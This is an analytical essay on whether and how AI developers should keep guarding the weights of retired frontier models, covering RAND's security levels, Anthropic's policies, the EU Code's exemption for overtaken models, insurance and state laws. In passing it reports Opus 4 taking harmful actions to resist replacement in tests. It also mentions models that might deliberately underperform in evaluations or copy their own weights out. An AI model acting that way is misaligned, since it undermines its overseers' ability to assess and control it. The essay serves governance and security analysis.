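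Retiring a model can make it cheaper to guard. Gordon and Loeb observe that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be completely safe but useless. RAND (2024), in a study of securing model weights, notes that developers need to keep their models available online, which limits how far they can isolate them. Nobody needs instant access to a retired model, so its developer could encrypt the file, store it on machines without a network connection and divide the key among several people. The main drawback is inconvenience to researchers who want to study the model later.

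A second, weak reason to keep paying to guard old weights is that they might reveal design secrets the developer still uses. RAND agrees that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. But the architecture is much smaller than the weights, and many more employees need to know it, so it is easier to steal separately. A rival who wanted the design would probably bribe or hire an engineer before trying to copy terabytes of weights.

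Damage to reputation and legal trouble are stronger reasons to guard an old model, because they can outlast its sales. If a theft at any age cost the developer another $300 million in lawsuits, lost trust and attention from regulators, the measure would be worth its cost until about month 19. If that lasting cost were $375 million or more, the measure would always be worth its cost, since 4% of $375 million is $15 million. For a company worth $500 billion, $375 million is less than 0.1% of its value.

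On those figures, a large developer would be foolish to neglect the security of its old models, but a theft harms its reputation only if people find out. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, and if only half of thefts became public, the lasting cost of an exposed theft would have to be $750 million. Companies also play down the importance of their old models, as Mistral and Meta did, and investors who believed them would hardly punish the company.

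In a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the host asked Nevo, who led RAND's study, whether newer models limit the value of stolen weights. Nevo replied that this matters somewhat for competition between countries, though a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He was more worried about people using a model to do something terrible, and for that he did not care whether the company had a better one a few months later. His argument is convincing when the newer model is the developer's own, but it doesn't cover the case where an equally capable model is free.

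### Where an old checkpoint could be easier to steal

There is no public evidence that any developer guards its retired models less carefully than its current ones. But some of the reasons above assume that an old model's weights stay in the same protected place as the newer ones, and there are several ways they might not.

The most obvious copies to guard are backups and versions that the developer made for internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to test its models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, because an attacker might remove that training. A team that retires a product might forget about these test versions, but a copy that never refuses a request would be more useful to an attacker than the product that customers used.

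Copies at partner companies are harder to track. ASL-3 covered these copies too, but each partner has its own systems to protect. Anderson and Moore compare this kind of problem to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. When protection depends on the weakest participant, adding participants makes it less reliable. Two cloud companies that still hold a model after its developer has retired it add two more places to guard, and neither company earns much from that model.

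In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company may do best to spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable information, because it costs too much to protect, and to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. The profitable choice for old weights scattered over several partners' systems could therefore be to leave them as they are. Deleting the spare copies would be better for the public and is cheap, but somebody has to know where they are.

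Staff access to a model's weights tends to accumulate, and ASL-3 security didn't cover employees who had that access. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the biological danger Anthropic had in mind involved large numbers of people with unguarded access to a model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. That reasoning is weaker for a retired model, because nobody can jailbreak a model that no longer answers customers. Theft is the only route left, and one employee who published the weights would give everybody access at once.

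An old model's file may also be easier to smuggle out because it is smaller. RAND expects frontier models to keep growing, which makes copying them easier to notice. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its network may set the limit for its newest and largest model. If copying a one-terabyte file takes 11 days under that limit, copying an older 200-gigabyte file takes just over two. The developer would need a stricter limit for the older file to have the same time to react.

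Intruders can also wait. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, when hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence put a hidden entrance into software updates that about 18,000 organisations installed. They spied on more than 200 of those organisations and had undetected access for around 14 months. In the worked example, a developer's potential loss shrinks by more than nine-tenths in that time. A thief who entered during a model's first weeks, when security was at its best, could still have access after security had fallen to its lowest level.

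### RAND's five levels

RAND created a common scale so that companies and governments could discuss how well a developer protects its weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. Each level describes the most capable attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
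| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations |
| 5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's security levels depend on the attacker, so aging alone doesn't lower the level a model needs. RAND also defines a frontier model as one that matched or exceeded the best models when its developer made it, so Claude 3 Opus still counts. RAND leaves out models that don't need protection, and suggests that developers could eventually match their security to the risk each model poses. It also says there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it.

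Companies could save money by lowering an old model's security level, and whether this is reasonable depends on who would still want to steal the model. Level 3 might be enough for a model like Claude Opus 4, which would be of little use to leading states, but level 2 would not stop the organised criminals and terrorists who might want it. A model like Mythos Preview needs level 4 or 5 until free models catch up, because a state could use it directly.

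### What developers have promised

Anthropic's policy before 2026 came closest to a promise about old models, although it didn't mention retirement. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model. A model that had crossed one of its danger thresholds needed the stronger ASL-3 protections for as long as Anthropic kept the file, whether or not the model had paying customers. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if it could not protect them adequately, even with temporary measures. It also had to reapprove its safeguards at least once a year.

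A footnote to that promise let Anthropic lower its standards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that stops alone would fall behind less careful ones.

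Version 3.4, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. RAND's level 4 appears only among the recommendations, for models that could help design new biological or chemical weapons or that could automate research.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for models that help novices make biological weapons | ASL-3, as a condition for deploying or storing them | ASL-3 or better, with "equally or more robust measures over time" |
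| If Anthropic can't protect the weights | Temporary measures, then deletion | No rule about deletion |
| If rivals do less | May lower its standards, and must acknowledge the danger | Will keep to its own plans, but does not promise to meet the industry recommendations alone |
| Regular public reports | Summaries when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering models on public release and some internal ones |

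Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 has no end date, which is good for old models. But once the company withdraws a model from public use, it no longer has to cover that model in its Risk Reports. It may do so voluntarily, but outsiders would have no regular way to learn whether it was still protecting the weights as promised.

Anthropic's argument about rivals also fits old models badly. A company that pauses its next model may lose its lead, but keeping a retired model secure doesn't slow the company down. Guarding old weights is probably the easiest unconditional promise for a developer to make. The best objection is that guarding them achieves little if a rival gives away an equally dangerous model. That is a reason to check what free models can do rather than wait for rivals to make promises.

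OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats the value of its security measures as partly dependent on how widely the industry adopts them. Neither document seems to include a specific promise about how the company will guard a model after retiring it.

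### Making it worth the developer's while

An audit could show whether a developer neglects its old weights before a thief finds out. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from AI companies, governments and other organisations what would most improve AI security. Better methods for auditing companies ranked seventh among the top priorities. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that they could profit from the recommendation.

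A useful audit of old models would be fairly simple. The auditor would need the names of everyone with access, proof of any deletions the company claimed, and a list of every copy, including backups, test versions and partners' copies. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its own procedures, and a company can follow every procedure in a policy that doesn't cover retired models. An audit works mainly through reputation, by letting customers and regulators see neglect before a theft, and doesn't reduce the cost of security.

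Customers may not react strongly, however. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada study, models companies whose clients can't see their security spending, and finds that they spend too little even when they try to signal their quality. The study proposes that a regulator either set a minimum level of security or shift the cost of attacks from clients to companies. Most of the people a stolen model might hurt are not the developer's clients, so the case for a minimum standard is stronger here than in banking. The EU has set one for the most capable models, with rules about when the duty ends.

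Shifting the cost to the company means making it liable for the harm. Anderson and Moore report that legal theorists have long held that the party best able to manage a risk should be liable for it. For stored weights, that party is clearly the developer. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm a theft caused, its yearly gain from the measure would never fall below $40 million, and it would never stop using the measure.

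No company can pay for the worst cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this problem of "judgment-proof" firms, whose potential liabilities exceed their assets. Suppose the $1 billion of expected harm is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected liability would then be only $200 million, which adds $8 million a year to its gain and keeps the measure worthwhile until about month 14 instead of month 10. Victims would also have to prove that a particular stolen model had helped the attacker, who would be running it on machines whose records only he controlled.

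Insurance might make up some of the difference. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer's storage, charge more for poor security or refuse to cover it. It could also charge a premium for each dangerous model that a company keeps, which would give the company a regular reminder to lock up or delete the ones it doesn't need. But insurance also weakens the developer's incentive to guard its models, since the insurer pays for part of the loss. Trout finds that insurers only sometimes reduce harm overall despite this.

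He thinks the frontier AI industry could benefit, but only if governments intervene. He favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it wholly owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

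Insurance against stolen weights would be especially hard to price. Nobody has a record of thefts from which to calculate the yearly chance of one, and estimates of the harm depend on how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory, which is disputed. Anderson and Moore add that insurers dislike risks that strike many clients at once. One flaw in software that every AI company uses could expose several developers' archives in the same week.

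Public money is the most direct remedy, because the public receives most of the benefit. In the example, a government would have to pay the developer about $5 million a year at month 12 and nearly $14 million a year at month 24 to keep the measure in place, for a benefit to others of $40 million a year. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security that individual companies can't justify commercially. However, a government can't easily tell what a company would have done without the subsidy. If the old model is kept in the same store as the new ones, the developer might be paid for protection it would have provided anyway.

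A government could avoid much of this by paying for technology instead of for each company's guards. The experts also prioritize a tamper-resistant hardware module that holds a model's weights and makes them very hard to copy. It might run a model too slowly or expensively for a service with millions of customers, but that would hardly matter for a retired model, which somebody might want to run a few times a year.

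## When the duty to guard a model ends: the EU Code and the pledge to keep old weights

The EU's minimum standard for guarding weights is Commitment 6 of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk" because their failures or misuse could harm society as a whole.

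### What Commitment 6 requires

*Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website by Zacherl, who helped to lead the drafting, reproduces the final text of the EU Code. Companies that sign it promise enough security to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable. They must protect each model "until its parameters [weights] are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

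Retirement is not on that list. Elsewhere in the Code, the duty to monitor how people use a model does end when the developer withdraws it from the market, so the drafters evidently saw the difference. The Code is stricter than artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which describes the security duty as lasting until a model is "publicly released or decommissioned" and so could suggest that retirement is enough.

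Each developer sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and a typical outside group, which the Code defines as about ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own hacking infrastructure. That is close to RAND's level 3. Developers must also consider other attackers they expect, given what the model can do, but the Code does not explicitly require them to stop states.

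The measures for protecting weights include:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption of stored and transported copies, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
- a list of the people and software with access, which the developer checks at least every six months
- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights
- background checks on staff who could reach the weights

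A developer can replace any of these with something that serves the same purpose. The register and the six-monthly check are the most useful for old models, because they deal with forgotten copies and staff who keep access they no longer need.

### Who has signed, and who enforces it

Signing the Code is voluntary. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign any of the Code. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was on the early list, and none of the well-known Chinese developers had joined by September 2026.

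Companies that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Article 55 of the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, with no exemption for those that free models have overtaken. A developer that stops guarding a model because the Code allows it would therefore have a good but uncertain defence.

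The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). A sales ban has no effect on a model that is no longer sold, so the Commission can only ask questions and impose fines over retired models.

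The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their security after AI agents attacked outside companies during tests, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Neither set of questions seems to have been about retired models.

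Claude Opus 4 also benefits from a transition period, which gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Anthropic retired Opus 4 more than a year before that deadline, so for now its own ASL-3 promise probably protects the weights more than EU law does. Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, gets no such delay if giving access to selected organisations counts as putting a model on the EU market.

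### The exemption for overtaken models

The EU Code applies the marginal-risk argument by exempting a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

A developer that never signed the Code can end a signatory's duty. If Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a strong enough model, for example, the Code no longer requires Anthropic to guard a weaker one, however dangerous the published model is. The Code also doesn't specify who has to publish a model's weights for the duty to end, so a thief could end it by posting the file on a message board. This makes some sense, because guarding a file that everyone has achieves nothing, and the duty would continue if the thief kept the file secret.

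The exemption also doesn't depend on defences. If software companies fixed every flaw that Mythos Preview could find, its developer would still have to protect the weights until a better free model appeared.

The biggest problem with the Code's exemption is the word "inferior", which the Code does not tie to any particular danger. It could mean that a model is exempt once a freely downloadable model is better overall, or only once the free model is better at each dangerous ability. The duty to guard a model could end years later under the second reading if free models keep improving at programming but stay weak in biology.

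The overall reading is simpler and closer to how people normally compare models. The drafters also wrote a more detailed test in an appendix but didn't use it in Commitment 6. The appendix lets developers do less testing on a model that is as safe as an earlier one, but they must compare the two one risk at a time, on both general and risk-specific tests, and allow a safety margin for errors. The Code also asks for effort in proportion to risk, which counts against long comparisons for an obviously outdated model.

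The Code's introductory principles support the stricter reading. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask readers to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and to take precautions where the scientific data are poor. Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and a model that has fallen behind in general but still leads in biology would carry that risk. The plural "capabilities" also slightly supports this reading, because a model that is better at one important thing isn't clearly inferior.

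The stricter reading seems right, but a developer could reasonably defend the other. The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on the question. It chairs a taskforce of signatories that is supposed to apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed monitoring, systemic risk and copyright at its meeting of 17 July 2026, but does not mention the exemption.

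The stricter reading would need at least four comparisons, because the Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. Researchers have compared free and closed models fairly often on the first two, and much less on the others. Under the Code's glossary, each comparison is between single versions of models, so a free model for biology and another for hacking can't jointly exempt a closed model, even if together they would give an attacker everything he wanted.

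### Opus 4 and Mythos Preview under both readings

The readings give different answers for the two Anthropic models:

| Model | If "inferior" means overall | If "inferior" means at each danger |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Exempt by April 2026 | Plausible for biology, but unproven |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possibly exempt since about October 2026 | No evidence yet that it is exempt |

Opus 4 scored below OpenAI's o3 in general ability, and GPT-5 was better than o3. Moonshot's free Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April 2026, eight weeks before Anthropic retired Opus 4. If the Code compares models by overall ability, its protection for Opus 4's weights would have lapsed while Anthropic was still selling the model, which is a strong reason to doubt that reading.

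On the stricter reading, Anthropic would have to show that a free model was better than Opus 4 at helping with biological weapons. It could start by giving the same written tests to the version of Opus 4 without refusals and to a free model with its refusals removed, with the same effort to get good results from each. Free models would probably score higher, but a trial with people would be more convincing.

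That trial would have to be much bigger than Anthropic's planning trial, which had eight to ten people in each group. If the margins Anthropic reported are 95% confidence intervals, and a free model really does raise people's scores by 10 points more than Opus 4, a new trial would need roughly 35 to 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its cost would be much smaller than the harm that guarding the file badly could do to other people.

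On the overall reading, the answer for Mythos Preview depends on whether free models have passed it. Kimi K3, released in July, scored higher than every closed model from before March 2026, but Mythos Preview came out in April. If free models took the average six months to pass it, they did so around October. Anthropic could settle this with ordinary benchmark scores.

Hacking is less clear. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the Code requires the closed model to be inferior, so a tie isn't enough. AISI could compare the two over a whole attack by running each about 30 times on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network. That would usually be enough to tell a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, while the 10 attempts per model AISI has used so far would not.

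On the stricter reading, a free model clearly beating Mythos Preview at hacking would not be enough to end the duty to guard its weights. Mythos Preview is much newer than Opus 4 and is presumably more capable in biology. If free models passed it in hacking this year and in biology in 2029, its weights would need guarding until 2029.

### Who checks

A developer decides for itself whether a model is exempt, and Commitment 6 does not require it to tell the AI Office about the decision or explain it. But a developer that claims a new model is as safe as an earlier one has to justify the claim in its report to the Office. The six-monthly updates to these reports cover only a company's most capable models on the market, so they would rarely mention an old one.

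In an open letter in November 2026, European campaign groups and researchers argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify them, Uuk reports. A decision to stop guarding an old model would be especially hard to notice because it changes nothing a customer can see.

Commitment 6 of the Code also has no rule for resuming protection if a retired model turns out to be better than the free one after all, for example because researchers found an ability nobody had tested. By then the developer might have stopped keeping track of its copies. By contrast, if a developer treats a new model as safe because it resembles a safe older one, and the older one loses that status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another comparison or apply the full rules.

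The Code requires developers to report serious incidents. It counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must report within five days of learning of it. The exemption covers only Commitment 6, so a developer that no longer had to prevent the theft of an old model would apparently still have to report it, though it would be less likely to notice the theft.

### Anthropic's promise never to delete

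Deletion is the simplest way to end the duty, because it makes future theft impossible and the developer doesn't need to prove anything about free models. Anthropic has given up this option. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public and, from then on, of models with significant internal use. The promise lasts for at least the lifetime of the company.

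Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, preferably by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that retiring models in a less threatening way will reduce this.
- Some users prefer a particular old model.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
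- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic described its pledge to keep old weights as small and cheap. Storing the files is cheap, but Anthropic did not mention theft or the cost of keeping them secure for decades. The pledge also conflicted for about three months with Anthropic's older commitment to delete weights it could not adequately protect, until the company dropped that older commitment in February 2026.

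The promise doesn't rule out deleting spare copies. One encrypted copy of Opus 4, stored offline, would be enough to honour it.

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its new retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company still offers the retired model to paying users of its chat service and to developers who ask. It also gave the model a newsletter, because in a retirement interview the model had expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, since the cost rises with each model it serves.

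A model can't be stored offline while people can still use it. This hardly matters for Opus 3, an early 2024 model that predates Anthropic's stronger protections and that free models have long since surpassed. It would matter more for Opus 4 or Mythos Preview, where continued access would rule out offline storage, the safest kind.

### Two objections to the promise

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish statistician Haggstrom says he thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made this promise, although he accepts that there is a considerable case for it. He rejects Anthropic's first reason outright, arguing that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its own AI, it should not have built that AI.

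His main objection is that a developer may discover a model's dangers late. Tests before release can miss abilities, partly because a capable model might deliberately underperform, and people have often found new abilities in models months after release. He imagines a future "Claude Opus 5" that turns out to be extremely good at building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down fast, but if the company kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or another AI could copy them out. He thinks that in a severe enough case, keeping the weights would be unacceptably reckless and Anthropic should break its promise to do so.

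Anthropic has since released a real Claude Opus 5, and the company no longer rules out that its current models could help experts with dangerous biological research. This is milder than Haggstrom's scenario, because Anthropic knew about the risk and kept selling the model with safeguards.

In many cases, deletion would also achieve less than he suggests. It doesn't affect a copy that has already been stolen, and the developer would probably have a newer model with similar abilities in the same storage. Deletion makes the most sense for a model with a dangerous ability that neither free models nor the developer's other models share. Such models might be rare, but a pledge to keep old weights without exceptions covers them too.

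A reader of Haggstrom's post proposed, as a compromise, that researchers study the dangerous model in an offline, high-security facility until a fixed date and then delete it. Anthropic could add an exception like this without losing much of what it wants from the promise.

The American blogger Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He praises the promise as better than anything he has seen from other AI companies, but wants it to last longer, because it ends if Anthropic goes out of business. He suggests that Anthropic commit to finding someone else to take over the weights until it is safe to publish them.

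Bankruptcy is probably the most serious gap in Anthropic's pledge to keep old weights. When a company goes bankrupt, an administrator normally sells its assets to pay creditors, and the weights of famous models would be easy to advertise. The buyer might be a company that never signed the EU Code, doesn't sell models in Europe and has no security team. An old model that was safe in Anthropic's storage could become easy to steal within months, or the buyer could publish it.

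Naming a custodian in advance would avoid that. The custodian would need to be good at keeping secrets, which suggests a government laboratory, though that would also give one government a copy. Funding is less of a problem. To use invented numbers, if offline storage for a company's old models cost $2 million a year and a fund earned 4% a year above inflation, $50 million would pay for it indefinitely. Anthropic would have to set the money aside while it was still doing well. A custodian with the power to delete a model in an emergency would also meet much of Haggstrom's objection.

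### Ending the duty by publication

Some of Anthropic's critics wanted it to publish the weights of its retired models. Mowshowitz calls this unreasonable because the weights would reveal trade secrets. He also doubts that it would be good for the models, since anyone could alter them or use them however they liked.

Other companies have published old models. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching it, and in August 2025 it released those of Grok 2.5, a version of a model it had launched a year earlier. By then, free models such as DeepSeek R1 were well ahead of Grok 2.5 in general ability, so publishing it probably added little danger. OpenAI has not published GPT-3 or GPT-4, and it trained new models for its gpt-oss release.

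To publish an old model safely, a developer needs the same kind of evidence that the stricter reading of "inferior" requires, but more of it, because publication can't be undone. A developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt can start guarding it again, unless someone has already stolen it. Publication can also attract the kind of community that kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 useful for years, so a model that is slightly behind when it is released might not stay behind.

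Since Anthropic has ruled out deleting its old weights and is unlikely to publish them, its duty under the Code to guard each model will probably end only when free models surpass it. The meaning of "inferior" therefore matters most for Anthropic, which has made the strongest promise to keep old weights.

### California and New York

American state laws give developers more freedom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer. The law does not set a required level of security or an end date for this duty.

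Whether the law covers retired models depends on the word "unreleased". If the word describes the weights, the law covers those of Opus 4, because Anthropic sold access to the model but never released its weights. This assumes that training Opus 4 took enough computing for the law to apply, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the amount. If the word means that the model is not yet on sale, the law covers no retired models. The first reading is more natural. It also matches the EU Code, whose measures for "unreleased model parameters" have to include models on sale, because the duty lasts until the parameters are published or deleted.

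Companies could reduce their duties under SB 53 in less obvious ways. A company could write a framework with weaker protection for old models, though it would have to publish a material change and justify it within 30 days. A company whose revenue fell below $500 million would no longer have to meet the law's main requirements, just when it was least able to pay for security. The law's rule on reporting thefts is also much looser than the EU's five-day rule. A company has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the theft of an old model wouldn't count if no one was hurt.

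New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe their protections for frontier models "within the large developer's control", which would have covered a retired model for as long as the company kept it. In 2026 legislators replaced much of the text with language modelled on California's, so the final law probably has the same uncertainty about the word "unreleased".

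A developer could remove most of this uncertainty itself. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template for safety frameworks that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53. METR interprets the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the developer will comply with Commitment 6. The developer could explain there how it interprets "inferior", which free models it compares its old ones with, and what it does with the files after retiring a model.
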